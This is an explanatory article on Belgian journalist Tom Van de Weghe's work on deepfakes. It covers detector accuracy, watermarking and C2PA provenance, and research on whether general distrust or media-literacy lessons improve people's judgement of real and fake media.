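# Tom Van de Weghe on media literacy and newsroom preparation for AI disinformation

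## From foreign correspondent to speaker on deepfakes

Tom Van de Weghe is a Belgian journalist who works for VRT, the country's Dutch-language public broadcaster. He reported from Beijing and then Washington, and spent the 2018–2019 academic year at Stanford University studying video faked with artificial intelligence (AI). He has since spoken about it to broadcasters, students and business audiences. He says journalists need ways to check footage before they broadcast it, and everyone else needs to know how fake footage is made and why people fall for it. Most of his documented statements on the subject date from 2019 and 2020, before anyone with a phone could generate realistic video by typing a sentence.

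A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks. Béchard (2019), in *Deceit Gets Smarter. Can Truth Keep Up?*, a feature for Stanford's alumni magazine, traces the first deepfakes to 2017, when people put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn actresses. By mid-2019 a few photographs were enough to make a deepfake, as Nurra noted in a newsletter for the International Journalism Festival, and tools for faking voices had also appeared.

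Synthetic media is the wider term for anything that AI has generated or altered, including harmless and openly labelled uses. Van de Weghe has used it more narrowly, for good uses only. In nexxworks' *Fake news is a psychological problem rather than a technological one* (2019), the write-up of a podcast interview, his examples include a Florida museum where a simulated Salvador Dalí talks to visitors, and a newsroom that corrects a wrong name or figure in a reporter's recording without re-recording it.

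A cheapfake, or shallowfake, is made without AI, by changing the speed of a clip, cutting it, or giving real footage a false context. Béchard's example is a clip of the CNN correspondent Jim Acosta arguing with Donald Trump at the White House. The website Infowars distributed a version that sped up Acosta's arm, so that he seemed to strike an aide reaching for his microphone. The White House cited the video when it revoked Acosta's press privileges.

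A video can mislead viewers even when it discloses that it is fake. A Belgian political party, the Socialistische Partij Anders, commissioned a video in which a fake Trump told Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. At the end, the fake Trump admitted that the real one had said none of this. Béchard reports that many viewers believed the video anyway and responded with outrage.

### Beijing, Washington and the assault in Henan

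Van de Weghe was a foreign correspondent before he began speaking on deepfakes. Fonds Pascal Decroos, a Flemish fund for investigative journalism, describes him as the first Belgian television correspondent in Asia. He set up VRT's Beijing bureau in 2007, stayed until September 2012, and also reported from North Korea, Tibet, Xinjiang and Myanmar. He then ran the Washington bureau until the end of 2016 and wrote a book about a polarised United States after travelling 20,000 kilometres around the country. Back in Brussels, he worked as a geopolitical risk analyst. Throughout his reporting career he also filmed, recorded and edited, so he knew from experience how much editing can change a report.

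To explain why the Chinese government likes to use AI on journalists, Van de Weghe starts by describing a beating. In late November 2008 he was in Henan, a province in central China, with an Australian cameraman and an assistant, preparing a report for World AIDS Day. In the 1990s local governments and businesses there had bought blood plasma from farmers and infected thousands of them with HIV through contaminated equipment, and the subject still embarrassed local officials.

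The most detailed account from the time is the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Belgian TV Crew Assaulted* (2008). A policeman questioned the crew early in the day, and two unmarked cars followed them. After several hours a group of men surrounded the crew and made them hand over a tape. Later, on a dark road towards the airport, eight men stopped the van again, dragged the three crew members out and punched them until they gave up the rest of the tapes. The men also took memory cards, a camera, a mobile phone and 1,800 yuan. "I thought they were going to kill us," Van de Weghe told the club. VRT protested to the Chinese embassy in Brussels and asked for compensation, an apology and a guarantee that its correspondent could work safely.

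The attackers' identity is disputed. Local people told the crew that the attackers were village and county officials. Reporters Without Borders, in a statement carried by the free-expression network IFEX, described them as about a dozen men recruited by the authorities. Henan's foreign affairs office denied that there had been an attack. Its spokesman, Wang Yuejin, said in China Daily's *Belgian journalists 'not attacked'* (2008) that four AIDS patients and four local officials had asked for the footage because it might harm the patients' image, and that there had been some jostling but no violence. Bandurski (2008), in *China says AIDS sufferers led attack on Belgian TV crew*, translated a similar version from the state news agency Xinhua and made clear that he did not expect anyone to believe it.

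The two sides also disagreed about who wrote the letter of apology that arrived in January 2009. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *FCCC Notes Apology, Partial Redress For Henan Beating*, five local officials who had taken part signed it by hand and enclosed a cheque for about 150 euro. Wang told reporters that villagers had written it and that Henan officials had no part in the incident, according to *Official*, an item from the Voice of America's Tibetan service.

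The accounts differ on some details. *CHINA* (2008), the entry in the Committee to Protect Journalists' list of attacks, dates the incident to 25 November, while the others give 27 November. Béchard, writing more than ten years later, says the police beat the crew and the Chinese government apologised, but the reports from 2008 and 2009 support neither claim. They do support the crew's central complaint that men stopped them, hurt them and took their footage, and the letter of apology makes the flat denial hard to believe.

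### From surveillance to deepfakes

The assault was a publicity disaster for China. Newspapers abroad picked up the story only months after the Beijing Olympics, when the government had just extended the looser rules for foreign reporters that it had introduced for the Games. Van de Weghe argues, in Béchard's retelling, that the authorities then found a quieter method. After the unrest of 2009 they tightened the rules again, and this time they relied on automated systems that tracked journalists, reported on their movements and removed articles and posts. The cameras had been there before, but "AI became the unifying element," he told Béchard.

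A reporter who is stopped from buying a ticket gets little or no news coverage, unlike one who is beaten. Van de Weghe thought that with the AI under development in 2019, his team would never have reached Henan, because the authorities could have stopped them from boarding the plane. Béchard cites Liu Hu, a Chinese journalist who exposed an official's corruption in 2013, lost his standing under the "social credit" schemes that score people's behaviour, and could no longer buy plane tickets or property.

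This is one correspondent's interpretation, and its dates are imprecise. Reporters may have faced some automated surveillance in 2009, but face recognition good enough to follow people across a city came some years later. Jennifer Pan, a communication scholar at Stanford whom Béchard also interviewed, expected AI to have an incremental effect at most because the state already suppressed dissent so heavily. Still, Van de Weghe's interpretation explains why he thinks of AI first as something governments use against journalists.

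His worry about deepfakes follows from this. "Imagine China creating a deepfake of a journalist or a dissident saying anything," he told Béchard, and he pointed to the country's vast archives of surveillance video. In April 2019 Chinese legislators were also considering a ban on distorting a person's picture or voice by technical means. He argued that a regime could use such a law to call a true but sensitive report a deepfake and prosecute the people who made it. Others at Stanford were thinking about elections. The political scientist Larry Diamond, for example, expected deepfakes in the 2020 American campaign.

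### The Stanford fellowship

Van de Weghe arrived at Stanford in the autumn of 2018 as a John S. Knight (JSK) Journalism Fellow. The programme has brought journalists to the university since 1966, and each fellow works on a project while drawing on scholars from across the campus. According to Béchard, Van de Weghe aimed to create instructional material that newsrooms could use to identify deepfakes and prevent their spread. These are separate tasks, since an editor may recognise a fake and still spread it by showing it, and a newsroom with no detection skills can stop a fake by refusing to run video from a source it cannot trace.

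Other descriptions make the project sound more like engineering. The International Journalism Festival's *Tom Van de Weghe*, a speaker profile in Italian, describes him as exploring the use of deep learning to spot deepfakes and of blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards, to authenticate recordings. Fonds Pascal Decroos mentions video forensics and authentication. The two versions are compatible, since a course for journalists has to cover the tools, but producing a manual is different from producing software. In July 2019, Béchard described the instructional material as work in progress. Later biographies of Van de Weghe mention the research but no published handbook.

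He gave nexxworks a simpler reason for choosing the subject than the one connected with Henan. He felt that too many people were playing the problem down, including some at Stanford, where academic staff at first accused him of being a "typical journalist fear monger". The usual objection was that Photoshop had long made it possible to fake pictures. He agreed, but answered that the fakes had become better and harder to detect, and that the tools were now so simple that anyone could use them or become a victim. His example was Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app that was popular at the time.

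The better objection came from Maneesh Agrawala, a Stanford computer scientist who was himself building software that edits a speaker's video by editing the transcript. Agrawala told Béchard that deepfakes were a relatively minor threat because most propaganda misinterprets real videos and images. A newsroom that taught its staff to look only for traces of AI would have let the Acosta clip through. Joan Donovan, a Harvard researcher on media manipulation whom Nurra quotes, made the same point about viewers, saying that small changes to existing footage present them with the same challenges as sophisticated ones.

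Heather Bryant, a former JSK fellow, was less calm. She had argued in 2018 that newsrooms were not ready for the growing number of people trying to deceive them. Van de Weghe told Béchard that hearing different opinions had helped, including those of people who saw synthetic media as good for news.

### Talks on deepfakes, 2019–2020

His public appearances on the subject fall within about two years, and the documentation is uneven. The hardest to pin down is the 2019 International Journalism Festival in Perugia, Italy. The festival has a speaker profile for him that presents him as a JSK Fellow for that year. But the printed programme of the International Journalism Festival for 3–7 April 2019 does not list him. It gives the sessions on faked video to other people:

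- "Deepfakes, shallow fakes and real deal journalism", a panel that included Ed Bice and Tom Trewinnard of the technology organisation Meedan
- "Preparing for the next wave: video fake news", with Hazel Baker of Reuters
- "Prepare, don't panic", with Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness

The organisers warned that the programme might change, so they may have added him late. Nurra's newsletter that June recommended two of the festival's deepfake sessions, neither of them his. He may have spoken in Perugia, but this is unconfirmed.

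The nexxworks interview, a podcast about innovation for a business audience, came out on 14 November 2019. In it, Van de Weghe called on people to start from distrust when looking at anything online. Besides deepfakes, the hour-long interview covered algorithmic bias, disappearing jobs and innovation at VRT.

On 28 January 2020, Van de Weghe spoke to people from his own trade at the Production Technology Seminar of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service broadcasters. His presentation, *Staying on top of deep fakes* (2020), was subtitled "an opportunity". He spoke for VRT, no longer as a visiting fellow.

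SXSW's *Video Verification* lists Van de Weghe for a panel at the 2020 edition of the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. The panel was to discuss how reporters and editors can detect fakes in unverified footage from breaking events and conflict zones. The other panellists were to be Cortnie Abercrombie of AI Truth, Laura Lucchini of the video agency Ruptly, and Derpfakes, a maker of deepfake videos. The city cancelled the festival that March, a week before the opening, because of the pandemic.

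The last of these talks is also the clearest example of teaching the public. In autumn 2020, Studium Generale, the public lecture programme of the Dutch university TU Delft, ran a free series on how to notice manipulation. TU Delft's *SG's Spotting Bullshit Lecture Series* (2020) lists a 50-minute Zoom talk by Van de Weghe on deepfakes on 15 December, after lunchtime lectures by others on troll armies, fact-checking and social media manipulation. According to the announcement, TU Delft's *Spotting Bullshit*, the talk would cover the state of the technology, its consequences for society and how people could prepare. Anyone could join, and the university offers a recording.

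Little is documented in Dutch or English about Van de Weghe's talks in Belgium beyond interviews and speaker biographies. School visits and local library evenings often leave no trace online, so he may well have given lectures or workshops there, but there is no firm example with a date, an audience and deepfakes as the announced subject.

### Technology and geopolitics

His main focus has since moved back towards China. VRT NWS, the broadcaster's news department, presents him as its expert on geopolitics and technology. He has written another book on China, *Terug naar China*, co-hosts podcasts on China and on Europe, and curates Wintercircus, an innovation hub in Ghent.

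His keynote at Techorama, a conference for software developers in Antwerp, shows how his subject has changed. The organisers scheduled it for 13 May 2026, the last day, from 17:15 to 18:15. Techorama's *How 5000 years of history is shaping the AI era* describes a talk about how China, the state that once took his tapes, has repeatedly used technology to build and keep power, with examples from gunpowder to the AI company DeepSeek. The abstract does not mention disinformation, and deepfakes appear only in the speaker's biography, as something he studied at Stanford.

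He has not necessarily dropped the subject. SuperNova's *Tom Van de Weghe*, an undated speaker page from a technology festival, lists disinformation among his specialities and credits him with "pioneering research on deepfakes". Festival biographies are promotional, and this one gives no title for his talk, so it shows what he offers to speak about but not whether he spoke about it there.

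## Technical checks: detectors, watermarks and records of origin

In a 2019 interview with nexxworks, Van de Weghe described three technical defences against deepfakes: software that scans a video for anomalies, a cryptographic watermark or signature, and a blockchain record of where each segment came from. A newsroom can run the scanning software on any clip it receives, but watermarks, signatures and origin records help only if someone added them earlier, usually when filming or publishing.

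### Detectors

His example of a detector was Sherlock AI, which some fellow students at Stanford built. It searched for anomalies with the same deep learning techniques used to make deepfakes. It seems to have no published accuracy figures, but the general method is standard. Developers train a neural network on thousands of clips labeled "real" or "fake" until its scores separate the two groups. When a journalist uploads a new clip, the software measures features such as fine-grained noise or the way objects move between frames, and computes how closely the clip resembles the fakes in its training data. If the score passes a threshold, the journalist sees a warning or a percentage, and in some newer tools a written explanation.

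Detection tools are easy to get, but their results are harder to interpret. The University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024) describes a free website that anyone can use, and Northwestern University's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024) describes a free platform for verified journalists. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) warns that a tool that can spot AI-generated images may miss a face swap in a video, and that most online tools come with too little information about their development for users to evaluate them.

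In Facebook's 2020 deepfake detection contest, the best of more than 3,500 systems was right 65% of the time (Fortune, 2020). Detectors now score above 97% on some research datasets, but they do much worse on fakes from generators that were not in their training data. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid tested published detectors on a sample of new deepfakes of people talking to a camera. One detector that had caught 98% of the fakes in its original test data caught 39% of the new ones. Another fell from 88% to 15%, and a third from 69% to 3.5%. One retrained detector caught 90% of the new fakes but labelled 91% of the real videos in its old test data as fake. The best voice detector's accuracy also fell, from 99.5% to about 60%.

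Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real clip. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to make fake videos from the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. Seven older detectors that had scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on public datasets averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these videos. *SynthForensics* (2026) found that the AUC of detectors built to examine faces fell by an average of 0.27 on fully synthetic video.

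Commercial detectors also make mistakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detector, cites a test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024.

Compression also makes detectors less accurate. Social media platforms re-encode uploads to save space, which removes fine detail that viewers hardly notice but many detectors depend on. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, ran 10,000 videos through simulated chains of reposts on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X, then tested 18 detectors on them. One of the strongest, WaveRep, had an AUC of 0.93 before compression but was close to chance within five re-encodes. When the threshold was set so that a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing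 on social media, the proportion of fakes flagged by specially trained AI models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Both groups simulated the sharing, so the loss on any given real clip may be smaller. Still, a news desk that gets eyewitness video through a messaging app should ask the sender for the original file before running a detector.

D3, the detector with the highest AUC in the test by Liu and colleagues, flagged nearly half of all real videos as fake at its default setting. Its false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with camera faults common in phone footage, such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grain in low light. Detectors that reason about a video's content missed more fakes in scenes of war, crime or disaster, which are the clips a news desk most needs to check.

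People did no better in the same study, where 212 undergraduates got 55% of their judgments right on 22 clips and 13 AI specialists got 52%.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a news desk receives 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real clips. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 real clips, so only about 27% of its warnings will be correct. The detector sounds very accurate, but most of its warnings are wrong because real clips far outnumber fakes.

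The measured rates are worse than the invented ones. The table applies two results from Liu and colleagues to the same 1,000 clips.

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 20 | Real clips flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (90% caught, 5% false alarms) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| WaveRep, set to 1% false alarms | 3 | 10 | 22% |
| D3, default setting | 15 | 430 | 3% |

An editor who dropped every flagged clip would discard a lot of true reporting, possibly from the witnesses who took the greatest risks to film it. A flag is a reason to start checking. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence than it seems. In the illustrative case, 931 of the 933 unflagged clips (99.8%) are real, but 98% of all the clips were real already.

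The same tool is far more useful later in the process. If the desk runs it only on clips that already look doubtful for other reasons, and half of those are fake, then 95% of its flags are right, because a larger share of the clips it checks are fake. So it makes sense to trace the source before running the detector, although free upload pages make it easy to do the reverse.

Forensic experts sometimes cannot tell whether a recording is real. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) records a panel at which Sam Gregory of Witness discussed a service that connects journalists with such experts. They proved that a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible was real, but could not determine whether a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians was authentic. Gregory added that proof is harder to get when the speakers aren't using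 English, which matters to a Dutch-language broadcaster.

### Watermarks and signatures

Van de Weghe spoke of using cryptography to create a "digital watermark signature". This runs together two techniques that fail in different ways.

A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a finished image or video by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. A journalist can later use matching software to check for the pattern. A publisher can mark genuine footage, and an AI company can mark everything its generator produces. The difficulty is that the pattern has to survive when someone resizes, copies or alters the picture, as Carson, a newspaper photographer who held the same Stanford fellowship six years after Van de Weghe, explains in the guide *Seeing is no longer believing*.

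A missing watermark proves little, since anyone planning to deceive can choose a generator that adds none. Liu and colleagues suggest building the mark into the random noise a generator starts from, so that removing it would ruin the picture. That might stop people from removing marks, but it would not make every developer add them.

A digital signature doesn't change the picture. The camera or the publisher's software runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and signs that string with a private key. The journalist's software computes the string again from the file it received and uses the matching public key to check the signature. The check either passes or fails, and changing a single pixel makes it fail. This is too strict for everyday news work, where cropping a picture, adding a subtitle or forwarding it in a message breaks the match even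 when nobody has deceived anyone.

### From blockchain to C2PA

The blockchain idea was meant to deal with edited video. Each segment of a video would have its own "smart contract", a small program on the shared ledger that is linked to the segment's fingerprint and source. Someone who distrusted a clip could look up where its segments came from.

A blockchain cannot verify that an entry is true. A person could register a deepfake as original footage, and the ledger would preserve that false record. Also, most clips that worry a news desk come from strangers who have never registered anything.

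Broadcasters and camera makers have since settled on a standard that records a file's edit history without a blockchain. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe, the BBC, Google and Sony. A C2PA camera attaches a provenance record to the file, with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record together with a hash of the footage. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each round of changes, so a legitimate crop no longer looks like tampering. A journalist can run the file through a checking site to see who shot it, when, and how others edited it. Readers may see a small "cr" icon that opens the same information, though Van de Weghe doubted that many would look.

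When Carson wrote, around the turn of 2025, Leica had a compliant camera on sale for about $9,000, and photographers were still waiting for Sony, Canon and Nikon. Carson worried that local newsrooms could not afford the cameras or the changes to their websites. Cheaper options were on the way, including a $299 module that clips on to an existing camera. A free phone app combined C2PA with a blockchain.

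Video came later. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese column on AI disinformation and C2PA, Kodera (小寺, 2026) names Sony's 2025 PXW-Z300 as the first camcorder to support the standard. Sony has since added video signing to some of its other cameras. Priestley (2026), in *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*, reports that in September 2026 the two companies presented a near-live workflow that they said preserves a chain of authenticity through editing, packaging and distribution.

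The weak point is now the middle of the chain. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but Kodera reports that other editing programs, especially those made for news, do not. Archives, video servers and encoders need to support it too, and Japanese broadcasters cannot yet send the record over the air to a viewer's television. The column gives broadcasters five tasks:

- sign footage when filming it
- use the organisation's identity
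- check what the content management system keeps
- require C2PA support when buying equipment
- measure how many records survive the workflow

SMPTE, the engineering society that sets many of television's technical standards, published a report on content authenticity in November 2026. It contains requirements and recommendations for possible further standards (Priestley, 2026, *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*).

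Even with a complete chain, a valid signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer may be dishonest, and a C2PA camera pointed at a screen showing a deepfake will produce a properly signed recording of it. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) argue in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* that provenance improves transparency and accountability but leaves people to decide what to believe. For years to come, most footage will lack a record of origin, so a newsroom cannot treat a clip as suspect just because it is unsigned.

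For this reason Kodera thinks the purpose of C2PA has changed from exposing fakes, as people once hoped it would, to signing what is genuine. This helps with Van de Weghe's worry about governments that call true reports deepfakes, because a crew could show its signed originals. But a record that names the person who filmed can lead the police to a source, a danger Van de Weghe would recognise from Henan. A newsroom should therefore decide what the record contains before it publishes the file.

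### Real footage with a false story

Maneesh Agrawala thought misinterpreted real footage was a bigger problem than deepfakes, and told Béchard that the problem "is fundamentally a person lying". He later helped build a detector for lip-sync fakes, according to Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Detect Seemingly Perfect Deep-Fake Videos*, and expected an arms race between people who make fakes and people who detect them. Even a perfect detector, though, will pass a real five-year-old video of an explosion that somebody has posted as last night's air strike. It may even do harm if a hurried editor takes "no sign of AI" to mean "true".

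Ordinary verification can catch old footage of an explosion presented as new. A reverse image search on a few still frames may turn up an earlier copy and settle the question in minutes. If it does not, the journalist can compare buildings, road signs and hills with maps and satellite pictures to work out where the clip was filmed, and check whether the shadows and weather fit the claimed date and time. The person who posted the clip may have copied it, so the journalist looks for whoever filmed it and asks for the original file and other shots from the same spot. Someone who speaks the language should listen to the audio. A provenance record, if there is one, can shorten this work by giving a signed time and sometimes a place.

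To catch an edited clip, editors need to compare it with a fuller recording. The setting, speakers and date in the sped-up video of Jim Acosta were correct, so checking the place or date would have found nothing wrong. An editor could have exposed the edit by playing the clip beside the original broadcast.

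## Distrust as a starting point, and the case against it

Detectors, watermarks and provenance records all depend on somebody deciding to check. In his 2019 interview with nexxworks, Van de Weghe called humans "the weakest link". He thought most people would not check because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. A viewer who dislikes a politician expects to see that politician saying something stupid, so they have no reason to check a clip that shows it, even if the tools are one click away.

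Van de Weghe argued that anyone could now be the target of a convincing fake, and that few people would question one that suited them. He concluded that "distrust should become the basis" of how people look at online content, since any of it could be fake.

When Stanford academics called him a fearmonger, Van de Weghe answered that fakes had become better and easier to make since Photoshop. That was true in 2019 and is more obviously true today, but it isn't enough to justify general distrust. Anyone could be handed a forged banknote, yet a shopkeeper who refused all cash would lose far more than the forgeries cost. Whether general distrust is sensible depends on how common fakes are among the things people see, and on what people lose when they disbelieve something true.

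The argument also weakens its own advice. If people do not question what they agree with, telling them to distrust everything won't make them start. They are more likely to apply the advice to clips they dislike and feel justified in rejecting them. Laurence Van Elegem, who interviewed Van de Weghe for nexxworks, ended the article with a more workable rule, that people should be especially wary of anything that matches what they have always thought.

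### The fake Trump video

The fake video of Donald Trump telling Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement is a useful test case because some people believed it even though it was crude and contained a disclaimer.

The Flemish socialist party, sp.a, posted a fake video of Trump on Twitter on 20 May 2018, announcing that he had a message for all Belgians. Schenk (2018) transcribed the speech in *Belgian Social Democrat Party Uses Faked Trump Video In Climate Change Campaign*. The fake president boasted of leaving the Paris climate agreement and accused Belgium of signing it and then doing nothing but "bla bla bla bing bang boom". The party wanted signatures on a petition for stronger climate policy.

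The disclaimer was much weaker than later retellings suggest. The fake Trump said in his last sentence that climate change is fake, "just like this video". The sound dropped as he said it, and the Dutch subtitles had already stopped. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Belgian Political Party Is Circulating A Trump Deepfake Video*, anyone watching without sound could not tell from the text that the video was fake. Viewers who did hear the line still had to recognize that he was wrong about climate change but right about the video.

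The party said it had not meant to fool anybody. Its political director, Jan Cornillie, told Poynter (2018) that viewers had to be able to see the video was fake, and Trump's lips and teeth were smudged. Conner Rousseau, who ran the party's social media, said he had made it in a few hours with After Effects, a video effects program, but a spokesperson told Snopes that the party had commissioned a professional studio. If Rousseau's version is right, Belgium's best-known deepfake may be a cheapfake, made without AI.

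By early June the video had more than 100,000 views. Poynter found that several of the top commenters on Facebook and Twitter did not seem to realise it was fake, and that the party had corrected some of them in replies. Béchard may be right that many viewers believed it, but the 2018 reports rely on comments, and people who write angry comments are not typical viewers.

The episode supports Van de Weghe's view of why people believe fakes. A fake does not have to be good if viewers find it plausible, and Trump really had announced the American withdrawal a year earlier. The episode gives less support to distrust as the cure. One more subtitle would have shown most viewers that the video was fake. Even without it, a viewer who was not generally suspicious of online video could have wondered why no news outlet was reporting that an American president had insulted Belgium.

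Even a clear label can disappear when people share a video. *The Spread of Deepfakes in Digital Networks* (Tonello, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 video in which a fake Joe Biden called up Americans to fight in Ukraine. The Post Millennial, a news aggregator, posted it with a caption saying that AI had generated it. Another account, The Patriot Oasis, reposted it as breaking news, and that version got more than 8 million views. Readers eventually attached a correction, but nobody knows how many viewers saw the correction.

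### The liar's dividend

Sam Gregory of Witness gave journalists nearly the opposite advice in the same year. He called his talk in Perugia "Prepare, don't panic". According to DW Innovation's *Afraid of Misinformation?*, Hazel Baker of Reuters and the journalist James Ball also told their festival audiences not to overreact. Gregory expected that people would soon be unable to spot deepfakes by eye, but he warned against concluding too quickly that nothing can be believed. Most images were not fake, and if the public thought they were, that would help anyone who wanted to dismiss honest reporting. He expected journalists to spend much of their time proving that real recordings were real.

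General doubt also slows journalists' own work. Tonello and colleagues describe a "hyper-scepticism" in which every file is suspect, so a reporter has to investigate each one at length while the story spreads without their reporting.

Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford, was more worried about the public. He told Béchard that deceptive AI might "muddy the water" and make people more sceptical of all media when they already had little trust in journalism. He said that discrediting journalists was the first rule in the authoritarian handbook.

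The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it, and the excuse becomes more believable as the public hears about more deepfakes. Van de Weghe warned of one version, in which a regime calls a true report a deepfake and prosecutes the journalists. He asked the public to distrust what it sees, but he also feared governments that benefit from that distrust.

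The two positions are compatible if distrust means withholding judgement until one has checked. Someone who does this treats "that video is a deepfake" as another claim that needs evidence. A regime that controls its courts may also not need to convince anybody, so a more trusting public would not necessarily have saved the journalists. But Van de Weghe thought that people rarely check. Someone who distrusts a video and does not check it can judge it only by their existing opinions, and a government's supporters will readily believe its claim that an embarrassing report is fake.

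Comments on two recordings from Sudan's civil war suggest that people do judge this way. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified the most-liked replies to posts about them on X. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of a conversation he took part in. The recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his post and only 1.9% accepted it. Some commenters thought AI could not yet imitate the speakers' inside jokes and local slang, or the way they talked over one another. Better voice generators have since weakened that argument. Other commenters said that they had never trusted him.

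The other recording was a deepfake in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. When a news presenter posted it in March 2024, 82.1% of 106 comments expressed distrust. Only about a tenth of the reasons given had to do with AI, and the most common was distrust of the presenter, so the high figure doesn't show that the public is good at spotting deepfakes. Some commenters distrusted the post but still believed the recording was genuine, and defended what the general seemed to say in it.

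Mohamed concludes that political loyalties and the source's reputation influenced these judgements more than any skill at detection did. Popular comments on two posts are a small and partisan sample. Still, the finding is consistent with Van de Weghe's view of confirmation bias, and it is a reason to doubt that more distrust would make people more accurate.

### What warnings and lessons do to belief

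To find out whether a warning helps, researchers need to measure discernment, which is how much more often people believe true items than false ones. Suppose a warning about deepfakes lowers belief in false items from 40% to 25%, but also lowers belief in true items from 70% to 55%. The gap is still 30 points, so people have become more suspicious without getting any better at telling the two apart.

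The harm depends on how much of what people see is false. If 90 of every 100 items are true, a person in this example rejects 27 true items and believes 4 false ones before the warning, a total of 31 mistakes. After the warning, the total rises to 43. If half the items are false, the total is 35 both times. In this example, general distrust reduces mistakes only for someone who sees more false items than true ones.

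*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to Van de Weghe's advice, found much the same pattern. It randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch explainer videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos gave no tips on spotting such content. They made participants more likely to call online news false, but no better at distinguishing true from false.

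Tulin and colleagues used a discrimination index from signal detection theory, a stricter measure than the simple gap. It measures how well people tell true from false separately from their general leaning towards either answer. In the invented example above, the standard version of this index would rise only from 0.78 to 0.80. Tulin and colleagues explain the risk with the idea of a "truth default", which means that in daily life people accept most information without thinking about it. This is reasonable because most of it is true. A warning can interrupt that habit without giving people a skill to replace it.

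Practical tips work better, at least for a while. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none, then asked them to judge 15 images, ten of them fake. The best lesson paired each tip with an example picture, such as one showing merged hands or a reflection that did not match the man in front of the mirror. People who took it identified 74.3% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% for those who had no lesson. Those who got the same tips without pictures identified 68.8%. A spot-the-error game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

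The illustrated lesson may have lowered accuracy on real images, which was 80.0% in that group and 84.0% in the group without a lesson. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive, and the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about nine percentage points. Even so, the gap between belief in real and fake images widened, unlike in the invented example.

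| Group | Real items believed | Fakes believed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, before warning | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Invented example, after warning | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| Geissler and colleagues, no lesson | 84.0% | 38.7% | 45.3 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | 80.0% | 25.7% | 54.3 |

Two weeks later, the group given illustrated tips still caught more fakes than the group given no lesson, 68.4% against 63.5%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Tips about merged fingers also go out of date as generators improve.

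The effects of longer teaching seem to last better. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Some villages received four 90-minute lessons on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework, while the others received conversational English classes. The lessons improved pupils' ability to tell true from false information by 0.32 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread in their scores. Four months later, in a sample of 2,059 participants, the effect was still 0.26. At that point the effect on political news, which the lessons had never covered, was 0.31, and the pupils' parents had also become better at telling true from false.

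These results are more encouraging than those of the short lessons, but they come from a different setting. The course did not teach pupils to recognise deepfakes, and only about one in ten participants owned a mobile phone. The experiment is good evidence for repeated lessons with a teacher, but it cannot show that they would help a Belgian teenager judge a video.

People may need less distrust than Van de Weghe assumed. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined studies with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, and made slightly more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news. The analysis suggests that people who fall for false stories are often able to think critically but lack the motivation. This supports Van de Weghe's view that the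 problem is psychological, but not his remedy. However, the researchers asked participants to judge the news items, and people are rarely asked to do this when they scroll past news in daily life.

Some of the scepticism in these experiments may come from their design. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that studies with too many false items can make people more sceptical. Geissler and colleagues, for example, showed two fakes for every real image, a far higher proportion than most people would expect in a news feed.

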